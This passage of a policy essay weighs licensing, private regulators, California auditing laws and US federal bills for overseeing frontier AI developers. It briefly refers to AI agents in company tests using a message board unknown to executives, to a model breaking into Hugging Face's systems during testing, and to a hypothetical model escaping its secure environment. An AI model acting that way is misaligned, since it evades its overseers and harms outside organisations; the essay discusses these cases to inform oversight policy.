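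A licensing law binds every developer in its territory. This addresses Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that a careful company would stop while its rivals went on. Under a licensing law, the rivals would have to meet the same conditions, and going ahead without permission would be illegal.

Licensing also makes safety depend less on directors' courage. At present, a company can go ahead with a model unless someone stops it, and at OpenAI stopping it may require a committee of mostly part-time directors to defy executives, staff and investors. Under licensing, the company would have to wait for an official's approval even if the directors did nothing. If the official refused, staff could not get around the decision by moving to a competitor, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023, because the competitor would need a licence for the same work.

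The agency would still need truthful information, and most of it would come from the executives whom a weak board also relies on. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, a costly halt that few boards would impose, but it acted only after the second crash and later than regulators in China and Europe.

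An AI regulator could reduce this risk by sending its own engineers to read logs, taking reports from employees, and making senior executives sign applications under penalty of law. But executives can't report what they don't know, so if a licence had barred OpenAI from restarting its tests in July 2026 without approval, the company's first report to the regulator would probably have left out the agents' message board.

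### The case against a licensing agency

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single government regulator would be the wrong choice for frontier AI. Regulators can serve the companies they supervise even without bribery, because officials who know less than a company's engineers tend to defer to them. Ball adds that, besides AI companies, lawyers, doctors and teachers whose jobs AI threatens could lobby the agency to hold back useful products, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check the AI's answers.

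A government could also punish a company it disliked by refusing it a licence. A law that allowed refusal only because of catastrophic risk, with appeals to a court, would help against political abuse and against lobbying by other professions. It would do little about officials who defer to the companies.

Delay may be a bigger problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years to certify NuScale's small reactor design. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and Astra in September, so even a six-month review could leave an approved model out of date by the time it was released. People would wait longer for medical research and for tools to repair insecure software, while attackers used models from elsewhere. A legal deadline would help, but an understaffed agency might then approve models it had no time to study.

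Ball doubts that Congress would pay for enough staff. The office that enforces American export controls on AI chips has too little money and outdated computers, although both parties support its work. Licence fees could pay for an AI agency, but it would then depend on the companies it licensed. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable people and that private regulators would need the same specialists. The shortage of specialists is therefore a reason to expect any outside check, including audits, to be weak at first.

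Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. If an application cost $20 million, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but a fifth of the money of a start-up that had raised $100 million. A high threshold would exempt most start-ups. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks on OpenAI's behalf for rules that apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories". But a start-up would lose its exemption as it approached the frontier and became a serious competitor. Ball also warns that fixed thresholds cover smaller and smaller companies as training gets cheaper.

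The most serious objection is probably that a licence applies only in the country that issues it, because designing the agency better would not fix this. A developer could move its training abroad, and foreign developers would need no permission to continue. If they were less careful than the companies that stopped, the problem that licensing had solved among domestic companies would reappear between countries. A government could require a licence to sell a model as well as to train one, so that a developer that moved would lose its customers. It could also restrict exports of the advanced chips that training requires. These measures would help for a while, perhaps several years, but a lasting solution would need agreement between the main countries.

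### Ball's private regulators

Ball proposes letting private bodies compete to regulate AI companies. A government commission would license several of them after checking their expertise and independence. Each body would write its own technical standards, and developers could choose one to join. That body would audit its members every year, looking at each company as a whole instead of a single model, and certify those that met its standards.

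In return, certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits. If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could not sue the company for the customer's misuse. The company would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for its own use of its models. More than a year before the Hugging Face attack, Ball gave the example of a model that escapes from its secure environment inside the company and harms outsiders. Certification would therefore not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

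Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke the licence of a private regulator it found negligent, and every company that regulator had certified would lose protection. Companies would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But there are only a few frontier developers, so one private regulator might certify most of them. The commission would probably hesitate to strip protection from most of the industry over one company's failure, and doing so would also punish the careful companies.

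Private regulators could probably adapt faster than a government agency, and Ball is right that competition might produce better ways of testing models. The main weakness is that joining is voluntary. A developer that preferred the risk of lawsuits could stay out, and a private regulator could withdraw a certificate but not stop a model. The scheme therefore gives a careful company little assurance that its rivals will be careful too. Victims of misuse would also give up a right to sue in exchange for untested standards. Ball joined OpenAI after making the proposal, according to the author notes in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*.

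An Illinois bill, SB 3444, is worse than Ball's proposal because it would not make a company pass an outside check before getting legal protection. It would limit developers' liability for disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

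### California after SB 1047

SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would not have required officials to approve models, although it is often remembered as a licensing bill. Before they began training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the official digest reproduced by LegiPlex. The final bill also required yearly independent audits of compliance and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The auditors would have checked companies against legal duties, so a company could not have passed just by promising little.

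Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether anyone used it in risky settings. Pho reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the narrower SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, has since said Newsom should have signed the original.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

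The two laws define a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, which is a compliance audit. SB 53 does not require developers to have one, so the new laws regulate auditors more than they create work for them.

California went much further in recommendations announced on 18 November in the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

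These powers would be close to a licence, but a licensed developer has to wait for approval, while one subject to an emergency shutdown power can continue until officials learn of a danger and decide to act. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their own models, and the new plan would let the state order them to do it. The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so whether they become law depends on the next governor and the legislature.

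### What OpenAI asked for

In August 2026 OpenAI proposed amendments to California's SB 53 that stopped short of an audit requirement or a shutdown power. The amendments would require developers to monitor their most capable models during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Both changes address weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack had exposed. Developers would also have to notify any organisation whose systems their models broke into during development or testing.

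In the September post, Lehane endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 but said OpenAI would prefer independent assessments to be a federal requirement. The company also supported independent audits in a pending Massachusetts bill. Lehane wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for a state shutdown power or say who could order a company to stop. OpenAI has therefore asked for mandatory audits but not for a licence.

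### Proposals in Washington

The White House has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for this testing in August 2026. It had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not check companies' conduct against it. Neither this framework nor the White House accord that OpenAI's president signed in September requires a company to wait for permission.

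Two proposals in Congress would make outside checks compulsory.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Audits of the leading developers twice a year | Third-party safety reviews of AI companies' technology |
| Reception | Opposition from House Democrats, unions and consumer groups | Endorsement from OpenAI |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its main trade-off, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), is that developers would face regular audits but states could not enforce their own laws on AI development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the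 dangers of advanced AI. If the audits only tested whether companies followed their own policies, the country could lose stronger state rules and get little in return.

Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, suggests that H.R. 9925 could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. OpenAI's support for the bill, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, makes it harder for other developers to call outside review unworkable. The bill and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act will each lapse if Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027.

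The clauses to look for in either proposal, or its successor in the next Congress, are those on who chooses the reviewer, what standard the reviewer applies, and what happens after a bad result. The review becomes part of a licence if an official can block the model after a bad result, but if the only consequence is a report, the company's executives and directors still decide whether to go ahead.
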